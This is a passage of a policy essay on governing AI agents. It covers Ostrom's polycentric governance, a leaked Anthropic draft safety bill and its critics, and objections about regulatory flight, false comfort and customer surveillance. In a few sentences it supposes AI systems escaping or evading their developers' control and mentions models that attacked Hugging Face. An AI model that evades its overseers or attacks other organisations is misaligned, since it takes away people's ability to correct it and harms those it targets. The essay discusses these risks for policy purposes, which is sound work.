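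Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent much of her career studying how these arrangements work. In the early 1970s she and her colleagues compared neighbourhoods around Indianapolis that had small police departments with similar neighbourhoods served by the large city force. Residents with small departments reported service that was as good or better, although reformers at the time wanted to merge departments. Ostrom later found many fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had made workable rules without a central government or private owners.

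Late in life she applied the idea to climate change. She thought it was a mistake to wait for one global treaty, because cities, states and companies could start at once and others could copy whatever worked. Several authorities can try different rules, notice one another's failures and carry on when one of them gives up. For example, California can regulate AI agents even if the US Congress does not.

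Many separate bodies, each making small decisions, can make harm from AI agents rarer without forming a collective agent, much as thousands of separate doctors, water companies and parents reduce disease. This answers the argument that control of AI agents needs a single controller.

Ostrom's cases also show where polycentric governance may fail. A fisher who breaks the rules hurts neighbours who can see the boat and will catch fewer fish, whereas an AI developer in San Francisco may hurt a hospital in Canberra whose staff have never heard of the developer. Ostrom acknowledged that polycentric systems suffer from inconsistent rules, free riding and activity that moves to wherever the rules are loosest. People in these systems also learn mostly from mistakes, which works only if they survive them. For an AI system that could escape control permanently, many centres of authority might add delay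 and a few more chances to notice trouble, but they can't replace an agreement among the states that could build it.

### Rules written by incumbents

A common objection is that the largest companies will write the rules to suit themselves, and the history of SB 53 gives this some support. Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, and *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened its successor, SB 53, as well. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed the first.

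A more recent case concerns Anthropic. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
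- The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.
- Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) adds that a federal judge would decide whether to halt a model and that the bill would override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

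By this standard the government could hardly have blocked the models that attacked Hugging Face. They injured nobody, and before July no official could have shown a judge that a billion dollars of damage was imminent. The rule on payment also leaves a conflict of interest, because an evaluator whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still want the company to hire it again next year. Before 2008, banks similarly paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

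Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The bill would create a new power to block models, but its high federal threshold could become the only ground for stopping one, and the bill would also remove some state rules. If state laws would have stopped 40 of the 100 operators, replacing them with a federal law that stopped 20 would make things worse.

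Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company wrote the draft because congressional offices had asked how ideas it had promoted for months would look in legal language. The draft left out some things Anthropic wants, partly because the company was still working out whether and how to turn newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on pacing AI development, into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it, and that the draft could become the starting point for a compromise. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to rewrite part of the bill after safety advocates objected.

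Mowshowitz has the stronger argument. The newness of Amodei's ideas may explain why the draft left them out, but it doesn't explain why the draft made a dangerous model so hard to block. The episode doesn't count against regulation in general, since critics read the draft and the company promised changes within days. But the critics could read it only because somebody leaked it. A simple protection would be a federal law that sets a minimum and leaves states free to go further.

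### Flight, false comfort and surveillance

Some operators will move to avoid a rule. If 20 of the 72 who stopped set up again in another country, 48 of the original 100 would remain, and harm would fall by 52% instead of 72%. Criminals move easily, as the spammers did after McColo, but large developers have to consider their data centres, staff and customers. So far OpenAI has responded to SB 53 by asking California to strengthen it. It wants the law to apply to models in training that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, a definition that would cover the Hugging Face attack.

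A weak rule might also do harm by making people feel safe. If a rule cut the harm per agent by 72% but led people to use 3.6 times as many agents, total harm would not fall. Economists once argued similarly that drivers who wore seat belts would take more risks. When Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003, they found that the laws saved lives, and found no significant evidence of riskier driving. However, drivers could feel whether they were wearing a belt, while someone who reads that California has an AI safety law may not know that it did not address the year's best-known AI accident.

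Surveillance is the hardest of these objections to answer, because gatekeepers must know something about every customer to refuse the dangerous ones. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 customers, 100 of them risky, and its checks catch 90% of the risky ones and wrongly flag 1% of the others. It will flag 90 risky customers and 999 innocent ones. Some of the innocent customers will lose their accounts, and the company will hold records that a government could later use to look for a journalist's source.

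Legislators can reduce the damage by limiting checks to customers who rent thousands of chips at once. These customers are few, mostly companies, and include nearly everyone who could train a very dangerous model in a rented data centre. Someone who sends false invoices to dental clinics needs far less computing power and would go unnoticed. Catching that person too would require checking many people who have done nothing wrong, and a society may reasonably decide to tolerate some fraud instead.
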